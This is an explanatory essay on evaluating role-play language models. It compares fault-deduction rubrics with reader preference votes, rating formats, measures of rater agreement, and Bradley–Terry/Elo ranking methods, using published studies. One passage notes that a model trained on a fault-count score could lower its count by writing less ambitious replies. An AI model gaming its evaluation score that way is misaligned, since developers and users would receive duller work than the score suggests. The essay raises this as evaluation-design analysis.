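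Suppose the newcomer in Maren's hut, whose coins are still lying on the bench, asks, "How will you know when it's safe?" Two models answer:

- Reply E: *Maren looks out at the storm.* "When the wind drops. Then we can go."
- Reply F: *She takes a coin from the table and stands it on its edge on the windowsill. It trembles and falls over.* "When it stays up." *She holds out the next coin.* "You have the first watch."

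A deduction rubric starts at 100 and takes off 5 points for a small slip and 15 for a serious fault. Reply E has no faults and scores 100. Reply F scores 95 because it puts the coins on a table when they were on the bench. But F also shows how Maren thinks and gives the newcomer something to do. If 16 of 20 readers prefer F, the rubric has ranked the two replies in the opposite order from most readers.

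A smaller penalty wouldn't help. If the slip took off only one point, F would score 99 and still rank below E, because E has the highest possible score and no reply can beat it, however good. The gap also grows over a session. Thirty replies like F, with a slip in every third one, would lose 50 points, while thirty like E would lose none.

The evaluator could add a 5-point deduction for giving the user nothing to do. Both replies would then score 95, and a bigger deduction would put F ahead. But someone has to decide how many misplaced coins equal one dull answer, and that decision is still a matter of preference, even if the table of penalties doesn't show it.

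### Setting a minimum standard

Fault checks work better as a minimum standard that every model has to meet. In the example, neither E nor F has a serious fault, so both go on to the readers, who choose F by 16 to 4. Reply D, which put the newcomer in the boat and brought back the dead brother, would fail and not go to the readers. Above the minimum, the fault count should not affect the ranking. Readers who mind the misplaced coin can still vote for E.

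MiniMax similarly applies a "Quality Floor Filter" in training, which discards signals below a baseline standard before the model learns from users' preferences. Using faults to set a minimum standard fits the evidence better than ranking models by how few faults they have. It is also safer if developers later train on the score, because a model can easily lower its fault count by writing less ambitious replies.

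The evaluator should fix the list of serious faults before seeing any results and limit it to defects that raters reliably recognise. The list should include acting for the user, contradicting the character card and mixing up characters, but not purple prose. As a quick check, three people can mark the same 50 replies. If they can't agree on whether a fault is present, it should count towards the measure of merit instead.

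The limit should be a rate, such as at most one serious fault per 100 replies, with a separate limit on sessions that collapse completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results show why one average can't cover both. Each rate also needs a count of how many times the fault could have occurred. If a model contradicts its character card in none of 100 tested cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if the conversations never touched on the card's facts, the zero isn't evidence of consistency. The main rates should come from ordinary sessions, with a smaller set of probing sessions for faults that rarely come up on their own.

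The measure of merit should then compare only replies or sessions that meet the standard. WritingPreferenceBench does this for creative writing by pairing texts that don't differ in objective correctness, so a scorer can't succeed by spotting errors. For role-play, the comparison has to show whether people would choose Maren's coin on the windowsill over her remark about the wind, which fault counts can't measure.

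## Asking people which reply or conversation they prefer

An evaluator can ask readers to score each of Maren's two replies or choose between them. With more replies, readers can rank them all or pick only the best and worst. They can also mark the moments in a session that they liked or disliked. The format affects how much work the readers do and sometimes which model wins.

### Scores and choices

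A score from 1 to 5 is quick to collect, and it shows how good each reply is as well as which is better. If both of Maren's replies get a 2, the evaluator knows that both are weak. But all raters have to apply the same standard throughout. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers talk to four chatbots and found that the scores depended heavily on the day, perhaps because different workers took part. They therefore tested all four chatbots at the same time. A conversation's final score also followed the later messages more closely than the earlier ones, so a scene with a strong ending may score better than it should.

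A rater choosing between two replies doesn't need a steady standard, because they only compare the replies with each other. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that this makes choosing easier than scoring. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an "8/10" for written fiction is ambiguous without a fixed reference.

A vote ranks two replies but doesn't show whether both were dull. If the rater must choose between equally good replies, a trivial difference may decide the vote. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which mainly studies model judges, warns that comparison magnifies small differences in tone or style, and that choices can be circular. A reader might prefer reply A to B for its warmth, B to C for its tension, and C to A for its sadness.

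Some teams also ask how strongly the rater prefers one reply. Lambert describes scales of five or eight points that run from one reply to the other. Developers often reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training a reward model, which discards the strength of the preference.

### How the formats compare in tests

The most closely matched comparison of scores and choices comes from a study of paintings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts agreed more when they chose between two paintings, with ties allowed, than when they gave scores from 1 to 5. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for scores. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, which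 is encouraging for using choices to evaluate role-play.

The experts made 45,900 choices but gave 3,750 scores. Choices kept their advantage over scores when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of each, but they still needed some scores to turn the rankings into levels. Comparing paintings also takes far less time than comparing conversations.

Asking people to choose did much worse in a test with chatbots. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) collected 400 conversations of about 30 messages each, and outside raters judged them in four ways. For the first three methods in the table, the raters considered the same eight qualities, including consistency and engagingness. For the fourth, they marked whether each chatbot message showed any of 16 behaviours. Each statistical test compared two chatbots on one quality or behaviour, and the last column gives the share of tests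 that found a significant difference.

| Method | Median minutes per conversation | Tests that found a difference |
|---|---|---|
| One score per conversation | 2.8 | 38% |
| Choice between two conversations | 4.4 | 13% |
| A score for every chatbot message | 19.9 | 54% |
| Behaviours marked in every chatbot message | 15.2 (for a shorter final list) | 55% |

Raters' choices probably revealed so few differences because each choice shows only which conversation was better, while scores also show by how much. Scoring every message also gives about 15 numbers per conversation, which makes differences easier to detect. The raters agreed more on which conversation was better overall than on overall scores, so choices may be reliable but coarse, in which case the evaluator needs more of them.

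The marked behaviours were also the best overall predictor of how people judged the conversations they had held. Common-sense errors were among the strongest single predictors, and these chatbots made them in about 15–20% of their messages. Counting faults should predict less when two role-play models both write mostly sound replies, because there are fewer faults to count. But the 16 behaviours also included merits, such as responding well to someone's emotions or building on what the user had just said, and an evaluator can count these in the same way.

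Marking every message is slow, and it may lead raters to inspect the conversation rather than read it as they normally would. Raters can instead mark only the best and worst moments of a session. This doesn't give a score, but it shows developers which parts to examine.

Smith and colleagues compared five methods and found that none was best overall. When two chatbots differed mainly in the length of their replies, the wordier one won 77% of choices between whole conversations, but 58% when its win rate was calculated from scores given to each chatbot separately. When a large chatbot was compared with a small one, the large one's win rate was slightly higher with separate scores (60%) than with choices between conversations (56%). Smith and colleagues treat a higher win rate for the expected winner as a sign of a more sensitive method. That is doubtful for the first pair, because seeing the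 replies side by side may have drawn attention to their length.

### Ranking five replies at once

In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, trained raters rank five candidate replies to the same message. They read the character's profile, the conversation so far and the user's latest message before reading the replies. They pick the best and the worst first, then order the other three by comparing them in pairs.

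The instructions define the worst reply mainly by its faults, such as forgetting the persona, contradicting earlier events or repeating old content, and the best reply by its merits, such as moving the plot forward or revealing more of the character's personality. They also penalize wordy replies, typically those over about 80 words, which is a matter of taste. Replies on *RP-Bench* average about 265 words, so many current models would often exceed this limit.

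Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies, so the developers have to split each ranking into pairs. Maren's first scene has five possible replies to the newcomer's question: A, B, C, D and the dull "The storm is dangerous. You should wait until morning." Suppose a rater ranks them, from best to worst, C, A, B, the dull reply and D. The developers can then pair only neighbours (C over A, A over B, and so on), pair the best and worst replies with all the others, or use every possible pair.

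| Rule | Pairs | Any reply over D | A good reply over the dull one | One good reply over another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours only | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best and worst against all others | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All pairs | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The best-and-worst rule gives seven pairs because C beats four replies and D loses to three more. In four of them, a reward model can pick the winner just by detecting D's mistakes. Only one pair teaches it to prefer a good reply to a dull one. With neighbours only, mistakes decide just one pair in four, but the other three comparisons are close and raters are less sure of them. RoleRM's training did not converge with neighbours only, and the other two rules worked better.

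The evaluator can reduce the influence of mistakes by applying the minimum standard before ranking the replies. If D fails and another good reply takes its place, the dull reply will probably come last. The best-and-worst rule will then produce four pairs in which a good reply beats the dull one.

Ranking five replies is tiring, and *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* reports that even experienced raters found it hard. In a later round on uncertain cases, several experts checked only the best and worst replies and dropped the cases they couldn't decide. An evaluator with limited time can ask raters for only the best and worst replies from the start, which still gives a preference for seven of the ten possible pairs.

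Ranking five replies produces ten pairs, but these carry less information than ten separate votes. Five replies can be ranked in only 120 ways, while ten independent choices have 1,024 possible outcomes. The pairs also all come from one person in one sitting, so treating them as separate votes would make the results look more certain than they are.

### One reply or a whole session

The result can also depend on how much of a session the raters see. Reply C might win a vote between single replies but do worse over a whole session, because Maren hints at her secret at the start, which leaves the newcomer less to discover.

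*RP-Bench* has 1,857 votes on single messages and 434 on full 12-turn dialogues. The model rankings from the two sets of votes correlate at −0.13, so a model's place in one barely predicts its place in the other. Among the 11 models in both rankings, GPT-4.1 is last on single messages and first on dialogues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rises from sixth to second, and Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from third to last. *RP-Bench* concludes that votes on single messages measure instant appeal and votes on dialogues measure sustained role-play.

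That may be true, but the evidence is weak. With only 11 models, a measured correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. GPT-4.1's dialogue rating is based on 52 votes, and its 95% interval includes the ratings of all the other models. The leaderboard describes Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as climbing to the top, although none of them has a single-message rating for comparison. The dialogues started from 20 adversarial scenarios, which may favour models that follow instructions carefully. The 116 voters cast fewer than four votes each on average, too few to tell whether their tastes differed.

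Other evidence suggests that it matters whether judges compare single replies or whole conversations. *TurnWise* (2026), a test of AI assistants scored by a model judge, treats skill in long conversations as distinct from skill in single replies. Smith and colleagues compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with one trained only on Reddit posts. The chatbot trained on dialogue won 80% of the choices between single replies but 70% of those between whole conversations. Part of that gap may arise because the people choosing between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those choosing between whole conversations only read them. People probably notice a reply that makes no sense more easily when it is addressed to them.

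Whole sessions are closest to what users experience, but comparing two of them could take more than an hour. At 265 words per reply, a session of 30 rounds contains about 8,000 words from the model alone. After reading a short summary of what happened before, a reader could instead compare two stretches of six rounds in about 13 minutes. For judgments of whole sessions, it makes more sense to ask the people who played them, since they have already read them. Finch and colleagues had each participant talk to two chatbots and then say which conversation was better.

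### Setting up the vote

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote what, and each model should appear on the left and right equally often. Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare AI answers, reveals the models' names only after the vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes from the site and found that the first answer won 49.94% of the time, so these voters didn't favour a side. Randomising the order is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and other raters may favour one.

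On Compar:IA, for each standard deviation that an answer was longer than its rival, its odds of winning were 8.3% higher after adjusting for other features of presentation. In an otherwise even match, that means a win rate of about 52%. A more varied vocabulary had a larger effect, with a win rate of about 54%. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

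But a longer answer may be more complete, and in role-play a varied vocabulary may improve the writing. Zilinskas and colleagues didn't find that the adjusted rankings measured ability better, and they recommend publishing both versions. Role-play replies can differ greatly in length. On *RP-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 534 words per reply and Grok 4.1 averages 137. Trimming the longer replies would damage the writing, so the evaluator can give both models the same target length, record the actual lengths and report how often the longer text wins.

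The ballot should have two tie options, "both good" and "neither worth reading". These prevent forced choices and also give some information about how good the options are, which a plain choice leaves out. For example, if half of the votes are for "neither", a model that wins most of the others is still not good.

Raters should answer separate questions about character and enjoyment, such as "Which one sounds more like the person on the card?" and "Which story would you rather continue?", because a reader may find reply B the most like Maren and still prefer to continue from C. Both questions should be on the same screen. When Smith and colleagues asked in separate tasks which chatbot was preferable, more human and more interesting, the win rates were often similar. When they asked the three questions together about one chatbot, raters found 70% of its messages engaging and 70% human-like,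 but only 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions together helped raters distinguish between them.

Voters should give a one-sentence reason for each vote. In the same study, words like "information" and "detailed" often appeared in the reasons when the chatbots differed in length, and "flows" and "contradicts" when they differed in training. For role-play, someone who doesn't know which model won can separate reasons about a mistake in the rejected reply from reasons about a strength of the chosen one. If most of a model's wins come from the other reply's mistakes, the vote is mainly another way of counting faults. The reasons are only a rough guide, because people don't always know why they prefer something.

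With two models, 100 pairs of six-round stretches and three raters per pair, the evaluator would collect 300 judgments. Showing each rater a fifth of the pairs a second time would add 60. At 13 minutes per judgment, the work would take 78 hours and cost $1,170 at $15 an hour.

### When raters disagree

The evaluator should report how often the raters agreed, but a plain percentage can mislead because raters sometimes agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement rate to the rate expected if the raters' answers were shuffled at random, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

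Suppose two raters agree on 60% of choices between two evenly matched models. Random answers would disagree half the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.50, or 0.2. Now suppose the raters check messages for a fault that each of them marks 5% of the time, and they agree on 92% of messages. Random answers at that rate would disagree only 9.5% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.095, or about 0.16, which is slightly lower than in the first case despite the higher agreement.

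An alpha of 0.2 for preferences may mean that the raters were careless, or that they read carefully and like different things. Showing the same rater the same pair again, preferably on another day and with the sides swapped, helps to tell which. Finch and colleagues had a second person judge 100 of their conversations, which measures agreement between people but not whether each person would give the same answer twice.

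If two raters have the same taste and are equally consistent, they should agree about as often as each repeats their own earlier choices. Suppose each rater repeats their own choices 90% of the time, but the two agree with each other only 60% of the time. Inconsistency alone can't explain that gap. If they prefer the same reply in a share *s* of the pairs, they will agree in about 90% of those pairs and in about 10% of the rest, where their answers match only if one of them chooses against their own preference. Solving 0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*) = 0.6 gives *s* = 0.625, so they have different preferences in more than a third of the pairs. If each repeats their own choices only 60% of the time, inconsistency alone can explain the disagreement.

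This test has limits. Raters may remember a pair and repeat their earlier answer. Careful raters will change their minds when two replies are nearly equal. A rater who always picks the longer reply without reading will look consistent. Including a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as A against D, will help identify some careless raters, and checking the written reasons will help identify others.

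An evaluator can also raise agreement by making the comparison easier, but this isn't always an improvement. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* compares lines from novels and scripts with replies written by a model. Disagreement fell from 14.2% to 2.8% after another model reworded the human lines to match the style of the machine-written ones. This removed clues about who wrote what, but it may also have removed some of the voice that readers would enjoy. The benchmark also keeps a pair only if the winner is better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Under that rule, reply F could never beat reply E because of its misplaced coin, however many readers preferred it.

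If the repeated pairs suggest that raters were careless, the evaluator should retrain or replace them. If they suggest that raters' tastes differ, the votes are sound, and the evaluator should keep them and record who cast each one. A 50–50 result may mean that nobody saw a difference between two models, or that half of the readers strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

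## Turning votes into a ranking

An evaluator comparing two role-play models can report how often each one won, but with five or more, raw win rates can mislead because some models may have faced weaker opponents than others. Most leaderboards deal with this using the model that Bradley and Terry (1952) proposed for paired comparisons in *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs*. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, market research and sport as the main uses of such methods.

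### From votes to strengths

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each competitor has a single strength, and that the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. If A has a strength of 3 and B has 2, the odds are 3 to 2 and A should win 60% of the votes. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If *s* is the logarithm of a model's strength, the log-odds that A beats B are *s*(A) − *s*(B), which gives this probability:

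P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* uses the same formula to train a reward model.

The evaluator chooses the scores that make the actual votes most probable. If A wins *w* of *n* votes against B, the probability of that sequence of votes, called the likelihood, is P^*w* × (1 − P)^(*n* − *w*). It is highest when P equals the share of votes that A won, so 60 wins in 100 give a score difference of ln(60/40), or 0.405. With more than two models, the likelihood is the product of one such term for each pair.

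With more models, a computer starts from equal scores. It raises the score of any model that has won more votes than the scores predict, lowers the score of any that has won fewer, and repeats this until the predicted and actual totals match. If a model has won every vote, its score would rise forever. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a benchmark for creative ideas, prevents this by adding a small penalty for extreme scores.

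Leaderboards usually convert the scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of log-odds is 400/ln(10), or about 174 points. A's lead of 0.405 is about 70 points.

### How many votes a ranking needs

If model A beats model B in a fraction *P* of *n* votes, the standard error of its lead, in log-odds, is 1/√(*n* × *P* × (1 − *P*)). For 60 wins in 100 votes, that is 1/√24, or 0.204, which is about 35 Elo points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so A leads by between 1 and 140 points and might win from just over 50% to 69% of future votes. With 400 votes at the same win rate, the margin shrinks to about ±35 points.

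Halving the margin of error takes four times as many votes, so separating closely matched models takes many votes. In the table, "detecting" a lead means its 95% interval excludes zero.

| True lead in Elo points | Win rate of the better model | Votes for a 50% chance of detecting it | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60% | 100 | 200 |
| 35 | 55% | 380 | 780 |
| 20 | 53% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
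| 10 | 51% | 4,600 | 9,500 |

A test with 300 votes between two models, not counting ties, would have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 56 points, or a win rate of 58%. Developers often make smaller improvements than that when they adjust an existing model, and a test of this size would usually miss them.

Ranks are even less certain than leads. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten false differences. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, simulated leaderboards on which some models were equal. Bootstrap intervals, made by randomly resampling the data many times and recalculating the ranks each time, contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% when no models were equal.

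Their alternative tests each model against all the others and corrects for the number of tests. If three of 20 models are reliably better than a given model and 11 are reliably worse, it ranks between fourth and ninth. Even when the pool included equally good models, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time. Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, publishes a simpler range based on whether the models' score intervals overlap. The intervals on *RP-Bench* are so wide that most models' ranges would cover most of the ranks.

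A narrow lead can also depend on a few odd votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) for those that most affected the ranking, and found that removing just two changed the top model, as they report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets have this effect because each vote pulls on a model's score in proportion to the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. A loss by a model with a predicted 90% chance of winning pulls its score down 1.8 times as hard as a loss in an even match.

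Huang and colleagues' result means that the top two models were practically tied. They looked for the worst case, so removing any two votes wouldn't necessarily change the leader. On MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. An evaluator of role-play models can run the same check and read the votes it finds, and should tell readers if the lead depends on two sessions that collapsed.

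### When the strengths don't add up

The model's main assumption is easy to test. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds in each matchup are 1.5 to 1. The model then predicts that A will beat C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a win rate of 69%.

Suppose A and C instead split their votes 50–50. No three scores can then reproduce all three results. If each pair received the same number of votes, the best fit puts A 23 points above B and B 23 points above C. Those scores predict win rates of 53% for A over B, 53% for B over C and 57% for A over C, none of which match the votes.

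The evaluator should first rule out chance. If the assumption were true, a gap this large would occur in about one in 50 tests with 100 votes per pair, but it would be unsurprising with 25. The evaluator should then check whether the same raters judged all three pairs on the same character cards. If they did, they probably chose A over B and B over C for different reasons. If C beat A outright, the preferences would be circular (intransitive), and any ranking would put at least one pair in the wrong order.

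Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the assumption on 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. For each pair of models, they compared the direct results with those implied by votes against shared opponents. For unrelated models, the two matched almost exactly on average. Methods that allow for circular preferences predicted new votes barely better than Bradley–Terry. These results support the assumption for Arena's broad mix of requests, but preferences in fiction may be less consistent.

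The assumption failed for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between different versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, which turns an expected win rate of 70% into 76%. One explanation comes from an example about two recordings of the same piece of music. Because the recordings are alike in almost every way, listeners decide on the few details that differ, and the better recording wins more consistently than its general appeal would suggest.

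Correcting for this hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a role-play model beats the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, 260 direct votes between two models gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes there were. By the same arithmetic, direct votes become more accurate than those estimates at about 370 votes.

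### What to do with ties

Suppose A wins 36 of 100 votes, B wins 24 and 40 are ties. If the evaluator drops the ties, A has won 60% and leads by 70 rating points. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, A has won 56% and leads by 42 points. The evidence that A is better is equally weak under both rules, because the margins of error are about ±90 and ±53 points, each larger than the lead. Anyone comparing leads from two leaderboards needs to know how each one counts ties.

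A third method, Davidson's model, treats a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. Here it would give the same 70-point lead as dropping the ties and would also estimate how readily raters call a tie.

Counting ties as half wins pulls the two ratings together, which makes sense if a tie means the models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question that assumption. Ties made up 30–40% of the votes in three Arena datasets. Four rating systems predicted outcomes 0.5–3% better on average when ties did not change the ratings. Ties were about 1.4 times as likely as usual on the easiest questions and on the most objective ones, but hardly more likely between models with similar ratings.

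Ties still give some information about how similar two models are. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Some role-play scenes may also cause ties by giving any character so little to do that all replies look alike, so a high tie rate on one card is a reason to replace it.

*Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* fits scores using only decisive votes and reports ties separately, which is also sensible for role-play. If the ballot distinguishes "both good" from "neither worth reading", the evaluator should report the two rates separately, because Bradley–Terry scores cannot show the difference.

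### Votes that come in groups

The formula for the margin assumes that all votes are independent, but votes from the same rater or on the same card are not. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of votes in each group that shares a rater or card, and *r* measures how alike those votes are, from 0 (no more alike than any other votes) to 1 (identical). *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction to comparisons of language models.

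Suppose 15 raters cast 20 votes each, and *r* is only 0.1. The variance is then 2.9 times as large (1 + 19 × 0.1). The 300 votes contain about as much information as 103 independent ones, and the margin of error on a 70-point lead grows from ±40 to ±68. Adding more raters would help much more than asking the same 15 for more votes.

Resampling by rater does the same job without an estimate of *r*. The evaluator draws 15 raters at random, with replacement, from the original 15, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a rater is drawn, all of that rater's votes are included. The evaluator then refits the scores, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting leads. If the lead depends on two enthusiastic raters, it will disappear in many of the draws.

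The same procedure works for cards. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, had 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling whole groups made the intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons, though the order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. A role-play test with votes grouped by both rater and card should resample once by rater and once by card, and report at least the wider interval. With only ten cards, even the wider interval will probably be too narrow.

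All of this requires a record of who cast each vote. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) had to treat each of about 89,000 Arena votes as coming from a separate user because the data didn't identify the voters.

### When opponents decide the order

Bradley–Terry scores account for the strength of a model's opponents. Suppose X wins 70% of its votes against a weak model, and Y wins 50% against a model rated 200 points higher than that one. X is then rated 147 points above the weak model and Y 200 points above it, so Y ranks higher despite its lower win rate.

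The adjustment reduces precision. If A and C have each met B in 100 votes but have never met each other, the margin of error on the gap between them is about ±98 points, compared with ±70 for 100 direct votes at a similar win rate. If two groups of models have no opponents in common and never meet, the gap between the groups can't be estimated from the votes.

The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes tests in which Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. A new model with few votes could look stronger than it was. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. According to its policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, it reweights the votes to correct for this and lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. Reweighting changes how much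 each matchup counts, but it doesn't add data for models with few votes.

Uneven matchups matter most when a single strength score can't describe each model, and in role-play they can determine whether a model ranks high for good writing or only for avoiding mistakes. In an invented example, one model is careful but dull, one is lively with occasional slips, and one constantly makes serious mistakes. Against the faulty model, the dull one wins 80% of votes and the lively one wins 70%. But when readers compare the dull and lively models directly, 60% prefer the lively one.

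With 100 votes for each pair, the lively model comes first by 25 points. If the dull and lively models each have 400 votes against the faulty model but still only 100 against each other, the dull model comes first by 28 points, although no reader has changed their mind. This happens because most of the votes now test whether a model can avoid obvious mistakes, and the dull model does that best.

A leaderboard that keeps many weak models in its pool could have this problem without anyone noticing. Applying the minimum standard before the vote removes the faulty model and leaves only the comparison readers care about. When comparing only a few models, the evaluator should also collect the same number of votes for every pair and publish the head-to-head results next to the scores.

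### Giving the scale a fixed point

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's score would leave them unchanged. Chatbot Arena fixed its scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114. A rating therefore measures a model only relative to the others on the same leaderboard, and 1,500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with 1,500 on another. The top-ranked model may still be dull if the others are duller. A rating also doesn't show whether readers agree with one another.

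Anchors, which are competitors of known quality, make the ratings easier to interpret. The most useful anchor for role-play is probably a set of human-written replies. These should come from several skilled writers, because raters might happen to dislike the work of a single one. The writers can answer the same scenes as the models, and raters can compare their replies with the models' in the same blind votes. For longer role-plays, the writers can play the character opposite the same simulated user. If the evaluator sets the writers' rating at 0, a model at −100 would win about 36% of votes against them.

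A second anchor should be correct but dull, like Maren's advice to wait until morning. An editor can make such replies from the human ones by keeping the facts and removing whatever is specific or surprising. If a model beats every other model but can't clearly beat this anchor, its high rating comes from making fewer mistakes than the others.

Both anchors should stay the same from one test to the next. If the human replies led the dull ones by 150 points in spring but only 80 in autumn, the raters or the scenes have probably changed, and the evaluator can't take a change in a model's rating as evidence that its writing has changed.

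## When users want different things

Suppose an evaluator compares model A, which writes like Maren's guarded reply A, with model B, which writes like her suspicious reply B. Sixty percent of the app's users like a slow build and pick A nine times in ten, while the other 40% want conflict and pick B nine times in ten. A wins 58% of the votes (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1).

A would also win 58% of votes if every user slightly preferred it and picked it 58% of the time. A's lead in Bradley–Terry scores is about 56 Elo points in both cases, and more votes would only make that estimate more precise.

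The two cases call for different products. If everyone slightly prefers A, the developer should release A, since keeping B as an option would gain almost nothing. If users split into two camps, releasing only A leaves 40% of them with a model whose replies they would reject nine times in ten. If users could choose between the two models, they would get the reply they prefer in 90% of scenes instead of 58%.

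An evaluator who knows who cast each vote can tell the two cases apart. Two votes from different users match 51% of the time in both cases (0.58² + 0.42²). Two votes from the same user match 82% of the time if there are two camps (0.9² + 0.1²), but only 51% if everyone shares the slight preference. With ten votes per user, about 74% of users would choose the same model at least nine times if there are two camps, compared with 4% if everyone shares the slight preference.

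### A rubric for each person

The PALATE benchmark is meant to measure such differences in role-play. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write a personal rubric for each of their five volunteers, using 50 of that person's roughly 1,000 rated turns. They also showed the model what the volunteer wrote next and had it look for what separated high-rated replies from low-rated ones of similar general quality. They told it not to treat a reply's length as a sign of enjoyment. Each rubric lists four things the person rewards, with counterexamples. It also describes each score from 1 to 5 and sets a minimum standard.

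A judge model uses the rubric to give a probability for each possible rating of a new reply, and PALATE takes the average. If the judge puts 20% on a 3, 50% on a 4 and 30% on a 5, the reply scores 4.1.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rubrics on sessions that weren't used to write them. When the judge also saw the user's next message, the personal rubrics ranked pairs of replies in the same order as the user 61% of the time, compared with 51% for a general rubric and 50% for guessing. Without the next message, the personal rubrics matched the user's order only 55% of the time. The next message helps because it often contains a reaction to the reply; for example, a user who has to repeat a question probably didn't like the answer.

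The 61% is an average of very uneven results. The personal rubrics matched two volunteers' rankings 71% and 74% of the time, but only 53–54% for the other three. For one of those three, the general rubric did slightly better, at 56%. It would be useful to also score each volunteer's replies with the other four volunteers' rubrics. If those worked as well as the volunteer's own, the gain would come from learning what people enjoy in general rather than what that volunteer prefers.

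### Sixteen models and five users

In the main test, the judge used these rubrics to score 40 replies from each of the 16 models to each simulated volunteer. No model was best for all five volunteers.

| Volunteer | Best model | Its score | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Qwen3-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-Max | 4.37 | 4.35 | 4.37 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.72 | 3.72 | 3.61 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.21 | 4.19 | 4.07 |
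| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.53 | 3.46 | 2.83 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.88 |

Different models scored best for different volunteers, but this is weaker evidence of different tastes than it seems. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within 0.07 points of the best score for every volunteer. Giving each volunteer their own best model instead of DeepSeek V4 Pro would raise the average score by only about 0.03 points, too little to distinguish from noise with 40 replies per score. The same three models were also the bottom three for all five volunteers.

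Qwen3-Max's rankings are better evidence that users want different things. It came first for volunteer 1 and 13th for volunteer 4, well behind the leaders. Volunteer 1's rubric rewards "character initiative", while volunteer 4's includes "action/fact control" among its most important criteria. On PALATE's general rubric, Qwen3-Max ranked 14th for following the user's actions without taking control of them. Volunteer 1 may therefore have enjoyed the same pushiness that annoyed volunteer 4.

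All of these scores come from simulated users and a judge model. The volunteers never ranked the 16 models, so nobody knows whether their rankings would match the table. Five people are too few to show how common each taste is.

### Larger groups

Studies of general chat have included far more people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people and linked each rating to its rater's profile. Its UK and US samples matched the census, so researchers could ask whose preferences an average rating represented.

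Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants to test how much personal data helps. They trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's ratings together, and another that also learned an adjustment for each person. The participants talked with both versions and the original model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the version trained on pooled ratings 4.3 points above the original and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Pooled ratings alone therefore produced about three-quarters of the personal version's improvement. Role-play may leave more room for individual taste than these short general conversations, but a developer should still try pooled ratings first.

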